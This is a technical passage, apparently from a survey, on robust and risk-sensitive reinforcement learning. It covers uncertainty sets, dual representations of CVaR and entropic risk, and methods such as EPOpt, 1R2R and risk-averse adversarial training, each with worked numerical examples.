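For the budget of 0.1 in the backup above, n = 3.69 / 0.02, so the designer needs 185 trials. Halving the budget to 0.05 takes four times as many.

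That is for one row, but the guarantee requires every row to be within its budget at the same time. A designer with 100 states and four actions therefore has to divide the 5% risk of error among 400 rows. Each row then needs 485 trials, for a total of 194,000. If each action has ten possible next states instead of two, a similar inequality for the total probability moved requires 796 trials per row.

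Longer runs require more accurate estimates. If a robot's estimated survival rate is 0.9 per step, the designer can guarantee a 30% chance of surviving ten steps only if the error in that rate is at most about 0.013. By Hoeffding's inequality, that accuracy takes a little over 10,000 trials.

These numbers are conservative because the inequality holds for any probability, including 50%, where estimates are noisiest. For the log of 100 fast steps with ten falls, it gives an upper bound of 24% on the fall rate, compared with about 18% for the exact 95% interval. The exact interval is the better choice when data are scarce. Even then, the set may be larger than necessary, since a policy can achieve its guaranteed return under many kernels outside the set.

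The choice of distance also determines which errors the set can contain. Under a limit on KL divergence from the estimate, every kernel in the set gives zero probability to the next states that the estimate rules out. If the log contains no falls, no kernel in the set allows one, however large the limit. A limit on the total probability moved can include kernels that allow falls even when the log contains none.

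### Large and continuous problems

The exact method needs a table with a row for every state-action pair. The simulated half-cheetah has 17 readings, and dividing each into only ten levels would give 10^17 states. The table would be too large to store, and filling it would take too many trials.

One rectangular set needs much less information. In an R-contamination set, the next state follows the nominal kernel with probability 1 − ρ and can be anything at all otherwise. The worst-case backup is

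(1 − ρ) × nominal backup + ρ × lowest value of any state

which is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 in the example. A program can estimate the first term from ordinary simulator runs. Ho and colleagues mention a policy gradient method for such sets, which Wang and Zou published in 2022. The drawback is that the worst state anywhere is usually one that the agent could not reach in a single step, so the guarantee tends to be very low.

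Designers of large systems more often describe the uncertainty by a few physical parameters, such as mass and friction. If they use 11 values of each parameter, they need 121 simulators to test a policy with two parameters and about 1.8 million with six, and they have to repeat the test whenever the policy changes. The parameters also affect every state, so the set of models is not rectangular and the hardness results apply.

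Gradient methods replace the grid with a search. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study systems that change continuously according to

dx/dt = f(t, x, u) + g_ξ(t, x, u)

where x is the state and u the control. The function f is the nominal model and g_ξ is an error term, which can be a neural network, whose parameters ξ must stay within a bounded set. Training uses a double loop like that of Zhang, Hu and Başar, with model errors in place of pushes: an inner search adjusts ξ until the model is close to the worst one for the current policy, and then the policy improves against that model.

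Veeravalli and colleagues prove that with exact gradients, the error shrinks by a constant factor per policy update. With gradients estimated from samples, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε. In their experiments on control problems with neural-network dynamics, discrete-time methods optimised poorly for the worst case, and the continuous-time versions did clearly better.

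The proofs assume gradient dominance, which means that the gradient is small only near the best possible value. Neural networks do not satisfy this in general, and Veeravalli and colleagues note that the condition may itself require a rectangular set. Without gradient dominance, the inner search can stop at a model that is bad but not the worst, which makes the computed worst-case return too high. An oversized rectangular set makes it too low, but the result is still a valid lower bound.

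## When two objectives give the same policy, and what the equivalence leaves out

A risk-averse score and a worst-case score can be the same number. Route A in the delivery example, which pays 100 with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise, has an entropic score of 57.5 at θ = 0.05 and a CVaR of 50 at α = 0.1. A risk-neutral operator gets the same two values if an adversary may alter the 0.95 within suitable limits. Whether risk-averse training also protects against a wrong simulator depends on what the matching adversary can change, though researchers often conclude from such results that it does.

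### Risk measures as worst cases

Grand-Clément calls a risk measure ρ concave if it has three properties. A return that is never lower never gets a lower score. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome adds the same sum to the score. And a blend of two returns scores at least as much as the same blend of their scores. When the number of outcomes is finite, every such measure has the form

ρ(R) = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + c(Q) }

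where Q ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes and c(Q) is a penalty that the adversary pays for choosing Q. If doubling every outcome also doubles the score, and likewise for other multiples, the measure is coherent. The adversary then pays nothing but must choose from a fixed set 𝒬:

ρ(R) = min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[R]

These formulas are called dual representations. CVaR is coherent, and its set contains every distribution Q that gives each outcome at most 1/α times its nominal probability. For route A with α = 0.1, the adversary may raise the failure probability from 5% to 50%, which gives the score of 50. The mean minus a multiple of the variance has no such representation, because it can rank a sure 0 above a gamble whose outcomes are all above 0.

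The entropic risk measure is concave but not coherent. Its penalty is the KL divergence from the nominal distribution P, divided by θ:

ρ(R) = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/θ) KL(Q, P) }, with KL(Q, P) = Σ Q ln(Q/P)

To find the worst Q, multiply the nominal probability of each outcome by exp(−θ × outcome) and rescale the results to add up to 1. For route A at θ = 0.05:

1. Failure gets a weight of 0.05 × e^0 = 0.05 and success a weight of 0.95 × e^(−5) ≈ 0.0064. The adversary therefore raises the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.05 / 0.0564 ≈ 0.887.
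2. The expected return falls to 11.3.
3. The KL divergence is 0.887 × ln(0.887/0.05) + 0.113 × ln(0.113/0.95) ≈ 2.31, so the penalty is 2.31 / 0.05 ≈ 46.2.
4. The sum is 57.5, the entropic score.

The distribution from step 1, Q*, minimizes the adversary's total. For any Q, that total equals ρ(R) + KL(Q, Q*)/θ, and a KL divergence is never negative.

Replacing the penalty with a hard limit changes the objective. If the adversary could choose any Q with a KL divergence of at most ln 10 (about 2.30) without penalty, the objective would be the entropic value at risk, another coherent measure, and route A would score 11.5. A route with a sure payment of 50 would then beat route A, although it loses to route A under the penalty. For any single gamble, some limit gives the same Q as a given θ, but that limit is 2.31 for route A and 0 for a sure payment. Exponential utility with a fixed θ is therefore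 not the same as a robust MDP with a fixed KL limit.

### From outcomes to transition kernels

In a sequential problem, Q is a distribution over complete runs, whereas the adversary in a robust MDP chooses a transition kernel. Grand-Clément connects the two with the chain rule of probability. The probability of a run is the product, over its steps, of the probability of the next state given everything that came before. Any Q therefore corresponds to a kernel whose probabilities may depend on the whole history.

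For the CVaR of the whole return, the limit on Q becomes a limit on a product. If p_t is the nominal probability of the transition at step t and q_t is the adversary's, every run of H steps must satisfy

(q_1/p_1) × (q_2/p_2) × … × (q_H/p_H) ≤ 1/α

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, describe this as one budget that the adversary has to split across the steps of a run. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 100 for a delivery and nothing if it fails. It has a 10% chance of getting into trouble, and then a 10% chance of not recovering, so it fails on 1% of runs. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is 90. The adversary can raise probabilities by a total factor of 10 over the run. It can make trouble certain and leave the chance of recovery unchanged, or leave the chance of trouble at 10% and make recovery impossible. Either way, the robot fails on 10% of runs and the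 mean reward is 90, the same as the CVaR.

The risk level in Chow and colleagues' planning program records this budget. Godbout and Durand prove that the level at any step equals α times the product of the ratios so far. In the example, the level starts at 0.1 and reaches 1 if the adversary makes trouble certain, which leaves no budget for the recovery.

Chow and colleagues write the adversary's probabilities as functions of only the time and the current state, but in general they must also depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose a robot makes two trips from the same depot, each with a 1/2 probability of earning a reward of 1. At α = 0.75, the CVaR of the total reward is 2/3. To lower the mean to 2/3, the adversary has to make the second trip certain to fail if the first succeeds, but leave it at even odds if the first fails. If the second trip's probabilities can't depend on the first trip's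 outcome, the adversary can lower the mean only to 5/6.

Because one budget covers every state, the set of kernels is not rectangular, and the ordinary robust Bellman equation does not apply. The equality also holds for only one policy at a time, and that policy must stay fixed while the adversary chooses. Violating this order caused the error that Hau and colleagues found in the planning program.

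### Applying the risk measure at every step

The problem is simpler if the designer applies the risk measure separately at each step, to the immediate reward plus the score of the next state. The adversary's budget is then renewed in every state, which makes the uncertainty set sa-rectangular. Osogami proved in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012) that this objective is equivalent to a robust one when the risk measure is CVaR. The matching uncertainty set contains every kernel that gives each transition at most 1/α times its nominal probability, and both objectives have the same best action in every state.

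Osogami extended the result to weighted averages of CVaR at several levels, because a single level gives limited control over the adversary. If α is small, the adversary removes the good outcomes altogether, and if α is near 1, it can hardly change anything. An average over levels lets the adversary make the worst outcomes much more likely while leaving some probability on the best. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Bäuerle and Glauner generalised the equivalence in 2022 to spectral risk measures, a class that includes CVaR.

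Value iteration can solve these problems, but the scores are more pessimistic. In the delivery with a chance of recovery, the adversary now has a factor of 10 at each of the two stages. It makes both trouble and failure certain, so the score is 0 instead of 90.

The score also depends on when information arrives. If a single draw decided the same 1% chance of failure, the adversary could use its factor only once and the score would be 90. Both deliveries have the same distribution of returns, so the returns alone don't determine the step-by-step score. Without discounting, the entropic measure avoids this problem and gives 81.9 for both deliveries at θ = 0.05. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, it is the only step-by-step measure whose score depends only on the distribution of the return, if the mean and the worst possible outcome are counted as its limits for very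 small and very large θ.

For the entropic measure, Osogami proved that maximising exponential utility selects the same actions as maximising

min over kernels of { E[sum of rewards] + (1/θ) × E[sum of the KL divergences at each step] }

where the adversary's kernel determines both expectations. (The printed formulas multiply the KL terms by the risk parameter, but the paper's own definition of the measure requires dividing by it.)

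Discounting makes the penalty on the adversary's changes grow over time relative to rewards. A reward at step t counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, while the penalty per unit of KL divergence stays at 1/λ, where λ is the initial risk aversion. In the safe-or-risk example, with λ = 1/9 and γ = 0.9, the penalty per unit is 9 at the start, but at step 38 it is equivalent to about 490 units of that step's reward. This relative growth is the adversarial counterpart of the shrinking risk aversion that made the agent switch from safe to risk.

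Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, discount the penalty too. Their soft robust MDP is

maximise over π the minimum over kernels of E[ Σ over t of γ^t × ( r_t + γ D_t ) ]

where D_t is the penalty for departing from the nominal kernel at step t. For each suitable step-by-step risk measure they derive the matching penalty, and they prove that the two problems give the same value to every policy that does not change with time, not only to the best one. A penalty of 0 inside a set and infinity outside it gives the ordinary robust MDP. A penalty of KL/θ gives Porteus's recursion with its constant aversion to risk. This is another way to see why Porteus's value is a lower bound on the entropic score of the whole return: the adversary pays less for every change after the first step, so it can push the result lower.

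The equivalence depends on how the objective treats a policy's randomness. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that always yields 100 and one that always yields 0. Zhang and colleagues average over actions without risk aversion, which gives a score of 50. The older Markov risk measures apply risk aversion to the coin toss as well, so the entropic score at θ = 0.05 is 13.7. Under these measures, the adversary can also reweight the policy's actions, and the uncertainty set changes whenever the policy does, unlike in a standard robust MDP. The two definitions agree for a policy that takes one fixed action in each state. For problems small enough to represent in a table, Zhang and colleagues prove that following the exact gradient of their version leads to the best policy, a guarantee the Markov risk measures lack.

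### Robust MDPs as games

A robust MDP can also have the same solution as an adversarial training problem. Grand-Clément describes an sa-rectangular robust MDP as a game in which the agent picks an action, then the adversary sees it and picks the next-state probabilities. In the s-rectangular case with a convex uncertainty set, the two choose at the same time.

In a game, the adversary may choose new transition probabilities on every visit to a state, and each player sees the other's past moves, whereas in a robust MDP, nature chooses one kernel before the start and the agent never observes it directly. These differences have no effect if both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, because neither then gains from remembering past moves. Such strategies exist for discounted returns under the usual assumptions, with finitely many states and actions and a closed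 set of kernels. An adversary that picks transition probabilities within separate limits for each state can therefore be used to solve a robust MDP, provided that training reaches the equilibrium.

The correspondence fails for some other objectives. When the aim is the long-run average reward and the set is s-rectangular, good strategies in the game may need to use the opponent's past moves, which the robust MDP does not allow. It also fails when one unknown quantity affects many states, as the mass did in the cart example.

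### Linear systems with Gaussian noise

The best-known equivalence comes from control theory. Jacobson showed in 1973 that, for a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the controller that minimises an exponential cost is also the equilibrium controller of a game against a disturbance. Glover and Doyle connected the long-run version to H-infinity control in 1988.

A single disturbance w is enough to show the connection. Suppose w is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ², and the cost is w²/2. The entropic score of a cost has the opposite signs from that of a return:

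(1/θ) ln E[exp(θw²/2)] = −(1/(2θ)) ln(1 − θσ²)

The score is finite only if θσ² is below 1. With σ² = 1, the mean cost is 0.5, and the score rises from 0.69 at θ = 0.5 to 1.28 at θ = 0.9 and 2.33 at θ = 0.99.

Now let an adversary choose w. Shifting the mean of the Gaussian by w produces a KL divergence of w²/(2σ²), so after the penalty the adversary gains

w²/2 − w²/(2θσ²) = (w²/2) × ( 1 − 1/(θσ²) )

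If θσ² is below 1, the penalty for any push exceeds the gain, so the adversary does best not to push. If θσ² is above 1, the adversary gains without limit by pushing harder. At exactly 1, shifting the mean brings no net gain or loss, but an adversary that can also widen the distribution gains without limit. Both problems therefore break down at θσ² = 1.

In the notation of the H-infinity game, κ² = 1/(θσ²), so a larger θ means a stricter limit on how much the system may amplify disturbances. Zhang, Hu and Başar's one-dimensional system has a penalty weight of κ² = 2.0736, so θσ² ≈ 0.48. If Gaussian noise replaces the adversary, the long-run exponential cost at this θ is finite only for the correction strengths k that they called robustly stable.

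For these systems, risk aversion provably protects against a wrong model. The small gain theorem guarantees stability under every stable modelling error whose amplification is below 1/κ, which is about 0.69 here. The proof assumes linear dynamics and a modelling error that acts through the same channel as the noise. Gaussian noise also matters because it gives disturbances of every size some probability, so an adversary that only reweights the noise can still produce any of them.

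### What reweighting cannot do

Many simulators have no such noise. The adversaries that match CVaR and the entropic measure can only rescale the probabilities of outcomes that the nominal model already allows, so an outcome with zero probability stays at zero. In a deterministic simulator with a fixed starting state, a deterministic policy produces only one run. The policy's score equals the return of that run for every θ and α, so it gains no protection. This is why route B kept its full 92 in the delivery example.

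Adding the missing failure at a tiny rate barely helps. If a route returns 100 except for one failure in a million runs, its score at θ = 0.05 is only 0.003 below 100.

A policy that acts randomly during training is a partial exception, because the adversary can reweight its actions. Risk-averse training then discourages a robot from walking where a single wrong step would be disastrous. This helps protect against errors in carrying out actions, but it does not prepare the robot for a different floor. In the standard simulator for balancing a pole on a cart, only the starting position is random, so reweighting its runs cannot change the pole's length. The improvement that Noorani and colleagues found on poles of other lengths must therefore have another explanation.

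### How far risk aversion protects against a wrong model

*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity* (Noorani, 2023) presents exponential utility as a less conservative way to achieve robustness than worst-case design. For example, people drive every day even though a fatal crash is possible, but a strict worst-case rule would keep them at home.

Noorani and colleagues give the most direct proof that exponential utility protects against model error. It is the dual representation, rearranged. If P is the distribution of runs in the simulator and Q is the real one, then

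E_Q[R] ≥ ρ(R) − KL(Q, P)/θ

Suppose route A really succeeds 85% of the time instead of 95%. The KL divergence is 0.070, and the real mean return is 85. The guarantee depends strongly on θ:

| θ | Entropic score in the simulator | KL/θ | Guaranteed real mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 94.8 | 70.3 | 24.5 |
| 0.0121 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 85.0 |
| 0.05 | 57.5 | 1.4 | 56.1 |

With the right θ the guarantee equals the real mean, so the inequality cannot be improved in general. Noorani and colleagues also derive a limit on the probability of a low return. If no return can exceed R_max, then

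probability that R ≤ ξ is at most (R_max − guaranteed mean) / (R_max − ξ)

For θ = 0.0121 and ξ = 0, this gives 15%, which is exactly the real failure rate.

The guarantee's weak point is the KL term, which covers the whole run and depends on the policy. Training maximises the score without subtracting KL/θ, so it may choose a policy that relies on the transitions the simulator gets most wrong. This happened when the delivery operator switched to route B. The simulator allowed no failures there, so if failures can happen in reality, the KL divergence is infinite and the guarantee is useless.

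The right θ also depends on how much data there is. Route A's entropic score at θ = 0.05 is the same whether its 95% success rate comes from 20 trips or from 2,000, whereas its worst-model score rises with the number of trips. A designer who wants θ to cover estimation error has to lower it as data accumulate. For small errors, the guarantee is approximately

m − θσ²/2 − KL/θ

where m is the mean and σ² is now the variance of the return. It is highest at θ = √(2 KL)/σ. After n independent trials, a 95% confidence region for a success rate contains rates with a KL divergence of up to about 1.92/n, which gives

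θ ≈ 1.96 / (σ√n), and a guaranteed mean of m − 1.96σ/√n

The second expression is the usual lower confidence limit for a mean. For route A, θ should be about 0.009 after 100 trips and 0.0009 after 10,000. But an operator's dislike of large losses need not shrink as more trips are logged, so a single θ can't represent both that dislike and uncertainty about the mean.

### Errors that persist

Averaging over many trips reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of a wrong success rate. If an operator applies θ = 0.05 to the average payment over 100 trips on route A instead of to each trip, the score rises from 57.5 to 94.9. But if the true success rate is 0.85, the expected average is 85 however many trips the robot makes.

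The difference arises because the matching adversary incurs a separate penalty for changing the odds of each trip. Lowering the success rate to 0.85 on all 100 trips would reduce the average by 10 but incur a total penalty of 140. A wrong kernel affects every trip without any such penalty. Exponential utility therefore gives the least protection against persistent errors when an operator applies it to the average of a large fleet, where those errors do the most total damage.

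Whether the kernel stays fixed within a run also matters. Grand-Clément considers distributionally robust MDPs, in which the kernel is random and only its distribution is uncertain. If the kernel is drawn independently at every step and the agent cannot observe it, only the average kernel matters, and under the usual conditions the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. For example, a fall rate that is 5% or 15% with equal probability at each step is equivalent to a constant 10%, so the robot survives ten steps with probability 35%. If the rate is drawn once and kept for the whole run, the reduction no longer applies, and the probability is 40%.

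An agent can also learn about an error that persists. Wang and colleagues construct a policy that does this when nature's kernel is fixed but the worst-case Bellman equation does not hold. The policy builds on standard model-based learning, and its worst-case performance approaches the best achievable as the discount factor approaches 1. Risk-sensitive training in a known kernel gives the agent no reason to gather such information, because the objective treats every probability as known.

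### Maximum-entropy training

Some training methods improve robustness without being risk-averse. Maximum-entropy training adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward at each step. The bonus is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, H = −Σ π ln π, times a weight the designer chooses. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) analyses which changes in the environment this protects against when the weight is 1.

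Their result for changed rewards is exact. In one of their examples, two actions pay 2 and 1. Suppose an adversary may replace these rewards with any r₁ and r₂ that satisfy

exp(2 − r₁) + exp(1 − r₂) ≤ 2

The original rewards satisfy this condition, so a policy's worst-case mean is its ordinary mean plus its entropy, minus ln 2. Always taking the better action guarantees a mean of 1.31, and tossing a fair coin guarantees 1.5. The maximum-entropy policy takes the better action 73% of the time and guarantees 1.62, the highest possible.

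For changed dynamics they prove only a lower bound, under several conditions. Every reward must be positive, and the next state must have finite entropy. The agent also has to train on a different reward,

(1/T) ln r + entropy of the next state

where T is the number of steps. The logarithm makes low rewards count heavily. The entropy term requires knowledge of the dynamics, unless the noise is the same in every state. The bound covers a set of kernels of size ε, measured by a divergence that is large when a kernel gives low probability to transitions that are common in training. This ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the run, so a more random policy has a larger set.

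The printed bound, T × exp(J), where J is the maximum-entropy objective with the altered reward, is missing a factor of exp(−ε). In a ten-step task with deterministic transitions, a reward of 1 at every step and two actions that have the same effect, the printed bound for a policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability is 10,240, although the return is always 10 and the entropy bonus adds only 6.9. Including the missing factor reduces the bound to 10.

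Eysenbach and Levine point out that their set differs from the usual KL and H-infinity sets, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over those. In their experiments, though, these policies coped with several kinds of change. They trained a robot arm to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the most damaging displacement of the hole. Standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did. On simulated robots with altered masses, a large entropy weight did at least as well as the two action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues, but a small weight gave much less protection. Eysenbach and Levine also moved a puck during a pushing task, and only the policy with the largest entropy weight could handle the bigger shifts.

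The policies succeeded because some of the many ways they had learned to do the task still worked after the change, not because they were cautious. Noorani and colleagues show that the maximum-entropy objective is exponential utility with the risk-seeking sign if the reference distribution over runs is uniform. The same KL formula applies, but here the agent chooses how to depart from the reference distribution to raise its return.

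## Combining the approaches when several dangers are present

A robot may face bad luck, an inaccurate simulator and a hostile opponent at once. Most methods so far guard against only one of these dangers, so researchers have tried combining methods. A combination helps if each method covers a danger that the other misses. If both guard against the same danger, it counts twice and the policy becomes more cautious than the designer intended.

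### How much of the variance is luck

Suppose a delivery returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the success probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The overall chance of success is 0.7, so the variance of the return is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

Var(R) = E over models of Var(R | model) + Var over models of E[R | model]

The variance from chance is 0.25 in one model and 0.09 in the other, which averages 0.17. The models' means, 0.5 and 0.9, each lie 0.2 from their average, so not knowing which model is correct adds 0.2² = 0.04. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applies this split to neural networks, and *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a version for reinforcement learning. In the example, ten trial deliveries would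 reduce the variance from model uncertainty to about 0.008 on average, but the variance from chance would still average 0.17.

A second route with a known success probability of 0.7 also has a variance of 0.21, all of it due to chance. For a single delivery, the two routes have the same distribution of returns, so any risk measure applied to that distribution gives them the same score. But over 100 deliveries, the standard deviation of the share that succeed is about 0.05 on the known route and 0.20 on the uncertain one, where the same unknown probability applies to every trip. A robust MDP distinguishes the routes, scoring the known one 0.7 and the uncertain one 0.5, but it ignores variance due to chance.

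An operator who worries about both dangers therefore needs both kinds of caution. But a designer who assumes the 0.5 model and also subtracts a penalty based on the full 0.21 counts the 0.04 twice.

### Training on the worst of many simulators

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) applied CVaR, the mean over the worst share of outcomes, to a collection of simulators. For the simulated hopper, they varied the torso mass, the ground friction, and the damping and inertia of the joints. The mass, for example, averaged 6 and ranged from 3 to 9. Each round of training has four steps:

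1. Draw 240 simulators at random from the chosen ranges.
2. Complete one run in each with the current policy.
3. Keep the 24 runs with the lowest returns.
4. Improve the policy on those runs with TRPO.

Training on the worst runs from the beginning was unstable, so the first 100 rounds used all 240 runs and only the next 100 used the worst ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues then tested the policies over a grid of physical parameters:

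| Trained on | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| one simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| many simulators, all runs | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| many simulators, worst 20% of runs | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| many simulators, worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| many simulators, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Both parts of the method helped. Varying the simulator almost doubled the mean. Concentrating on the worst tenth then more than doubled the 10th percentile but lowered the mean by 5%. The 5th percentile improved much less, so the policy still did badly in a few cases.

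The method's stated objective, the average of the lowest tenth of the simulators' mean returns, guards only against a wrong simulator. With one run per simulator, however, a low return could come from either a bad simulator or an unlucky run. In the delivery example, half of the 240 simulators would have a success rate of 0.5 and half 0.9. About 72 runs would fail, 12 of them in the good simulators, and the worst 24 runs would all be failures. Their average would be 0, although the stated objective gives 0.5. This mattered less for the hopper, where Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the differences between runs in one simulator to the starting conditions. In a task with more chance, a designer could make several runs per simulator and sort the simulators by their averages, which takes more computation.

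EPOpt applies caution once, to chance and model error together, so it does not count the same risk twice. It can also become less cautious as real data arrive. After each real run, the program gives more weight to simulators that would have made the observed movements likely. In one test, the true mass and friction were far from the values the program initially treated as probable. Five real runs were enough for a policy that could hop without falling, and 11 for a good one. TRPO without a simulator needed more than 20,000 runs to do as well.

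### One risk measure for a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has a log of past experience and cannot collect more. A policy trained on a model of that log may choose actions that the log hardly covers, because the model's errors make them look good. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, proposed using risk aversion against this danger as well as against bad luck. Their method, 1R2R, first trains several neural networks to predict the next state, each with its own estimate of the randomness. To generate practice data, it then repeats these steps:

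1. Start from a state in the log and choose an action with the current policy.
2. Draw a number of possible next states from the collection of networks.
3. Use the current value estimates to reweight these states toward the worst ones, as CVaR prescribes.
4. Draw the next state from the reweighted set, record the transition, and continue for a few steps.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on both the real and the generated data. The candidate states vary where the log has few examples, because the networks' predictions differ, and where the environment itself is very random. In both cases some of the candidates are bad, so the policy learns to avoid those situations.

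Rigter and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with normal distributions, the variance from chance and the variance from model uncertainty add. Applying CVaR once to the combined distribution therefore avoids one kind of double counting. Suppose chance gives the next state's value a standard deviation of 3 and model uncertainty gives it one of 4. The combined standard deviation is √(9 + 16) = 5, and CVaR at α = 0.1 subtracts about 1.75 times that, or 8.8, from the mean. Separate penalties at the same rate would subtract 5.3 and 7.0, for a total of 12.3.

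They tested what each part contributes on two tasks with random outcomes: exchanging currency before a deadline, and choosing drug doses for simulated HIV patients. The scores are averages over five seeds:

| Version | Currency: worst 10% | Currency: mean | HIV: worst 10% | HIV: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| no risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
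| one network instead of several | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |

On the currency task, risk aversion doubled the worst-case score but lowered the mean by a fifth. Using several networks made little difference there, which suggests that chance was the main danger. Both techniques seem to help on the HIV task, but scores for the versions with parts removed varied so much between seeds that the size of the benefit is unclear. On robots with deterministic dynamics, training without risk aversion diverged on several data sets. Risk aversion therefore protects against both dangers, though in different tasks.

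The method renews its caution at every step, which Rigter and colleagues acknowledge can make a policy too conservative. It also samples from the networks afresh at each step, so it treats an error that would persist in reality as a series of independent errors. The researchers chose the risk level by testing policies in the real environment, which someone with only logged data could not do. One setting controls both kinds of caution, so an operator can't choose strong protection against missing data and weak protection against bad luck.

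Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, treat risk from chance separately from uncertainty due to limited data. Their algorithm, for problems small enough to fit in a table, uses the entropic risk measure for chance and subtracts a penalty from the reward where data are scarce. The operator's risk aversion can stay fixed while the penalty shrinks with more data.

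This separation does not reduce the extra data that risk aversion requires. For a small permitted error, risk aversion multiplies the data requirement in their bound by the same factors that Essakine and Vernade found for learning by trial and error, with 1/(1 − γ) as the largest return. Bahrami and colleagues also prove that exponential growth in the data requirement is unavoidable in the worst case. The log must cover the states and actions that the best policy would use, and thinner coverage means that more data is needed.

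### A worst case that shrinks as the agent learns

A robust MDP with a fixed uncertainty set stays equally cautious even after the agent has learned which model is true. In August 2026, Ganguly and Křetínský, in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, proposed a set whose size depends on the agent's current doubt. The environment has a hidden type, such as calm or stormy, that stays the same throughout the run. The agent gives each type z a probability b(z) and updates it after every observation. The size of the set is

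ε = β × H(b), with H(b) = −Σ b(z) ln b(z)

H is the entropy of the belief, which is highest when the agent considers all types equally likely and zero when it is certain of the type. The designer chooses β. Unlike a set sized from a log using confidence regions, this set can shrink during a run.

The distance used here is the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of probability moved by how far it moves and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. Unlike a KL set, a Wasserstein set can include disasters that the nominal model rules out. In a five-state example, raising the loss from such a disaster from 50 to 1,000 increased the Wasserstein score by 807.5 but did not change the entropic value at risk, which uses a KL set.

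Their main example is a bridge that may be sound or dangerous. Sprinting across is worth 99 if it is sound and −1,001 if it is not, while crawling is worth 80 either way. If α is the agent's probability that the bridge is sound, the worst-case values, for sets that are not too large, are

sprint: 1,100α − 1,001 − 1,100ε

crawl: 80 − 1,100ε

The agent should therefore sprint only if α is at least 1,081/1,100, or about 0.983. The size of the uncertainty set cancels out, so an agent that has no such set and maximises its mean return under its current belief would switch at the same value of α.

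In the example, caution is counted twice. At α = 0.95, sprinting has a mean of 44, which already includes the 5% chance of disaster. With β = 0.5, the set subtracts another 109 for the same uncertainty. It also subtracts 109 from crawling, although crawling is safe on both types of bridge. If β is close to the upper limit that Ganguly and Křetínský recommend, about 1.44, an agent with no idea which type it faces even prefers to sprint, because the worst case for crawling approaches −1,020, compared with −1,001 for sprinting.

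In simulated flights through a canyon with uncertain wind, the method was about as safe as a planner that always assumed the worst, and it collected more reward. It performed almost the same as a planner that maximised mean reward under its belief. Ganguly and Křetínský acknowledge this and expect a larger benefit when the agent's beliefs are inaccurate, but that would depend on the kind of inaccuracy. If the agent is confidently wrong, its belief has low entropy, so its set is small just when it needs a large one. Entropy also doesn't reflect how harmful the possible outcomes are, so an even split between two harmless types of wind gives the same radius as an even split between calm and storm.

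### Adding a risk term to an adversary

An adversary that lowers the mean return does not necessarily look for rare disasters. For this reason, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cautious driver against an adversary that sought out risk. Both were neural networks with ten output branches, called heads, each trained on a different random selection of the data. During training, the driver and the adversary chose the actions with the highest values of

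driver: Q(s, a) − λ × Var over heads of Q(s, a)

adversary: Q_adv(s, a) + λ × Var over heads of Q_adv(s, a)

where Q_adv is the adversary's own estimate of its return and λ was 0.1. The task was a simulated racetrack, with small rewards for progress and a penalty of 2.5 for crashing or getting stuck. The driver practised alone for 550,000 steps, because it earned no reward if the adversary joined too early. After that, the adversary took full control of the car for one step after every ten of the driver's.

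These are the crash scores per episode, where zero is best. Random actions replaced the adversary's in two of the training conditions:

| Trained with | Tested undisturbed | Tested with random actions | Tested with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| random actions and risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| adversary and risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

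Against an adversary, the risk term had almost no effect on its own but improved scores greatly when combined with adversarial training. The comparison doesn't show that the driver's caution caused this gain, because the adversary in the last row also had a risk term, and training against a more dangerous opponent could explain part of it. The scores are averages of best results on a single track, with no measure of spread.

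The risk term measures how much the heads disagree, which mostly reflects a lack of data and has little to do with chance. If all ten heads had learned that an action causes a crash 1% of the time, their variance would be zero. The term affects which situations the two players experience in training, but it does not directly make the finished driver more cautious. The learning targets leave it out, and the driver uses the plain average of the heads during tests, so the final choice of action does not count caution twice.

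A successor from September 2026, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, uses the word "risk" differently again. Its method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

−( r + danger(s) )

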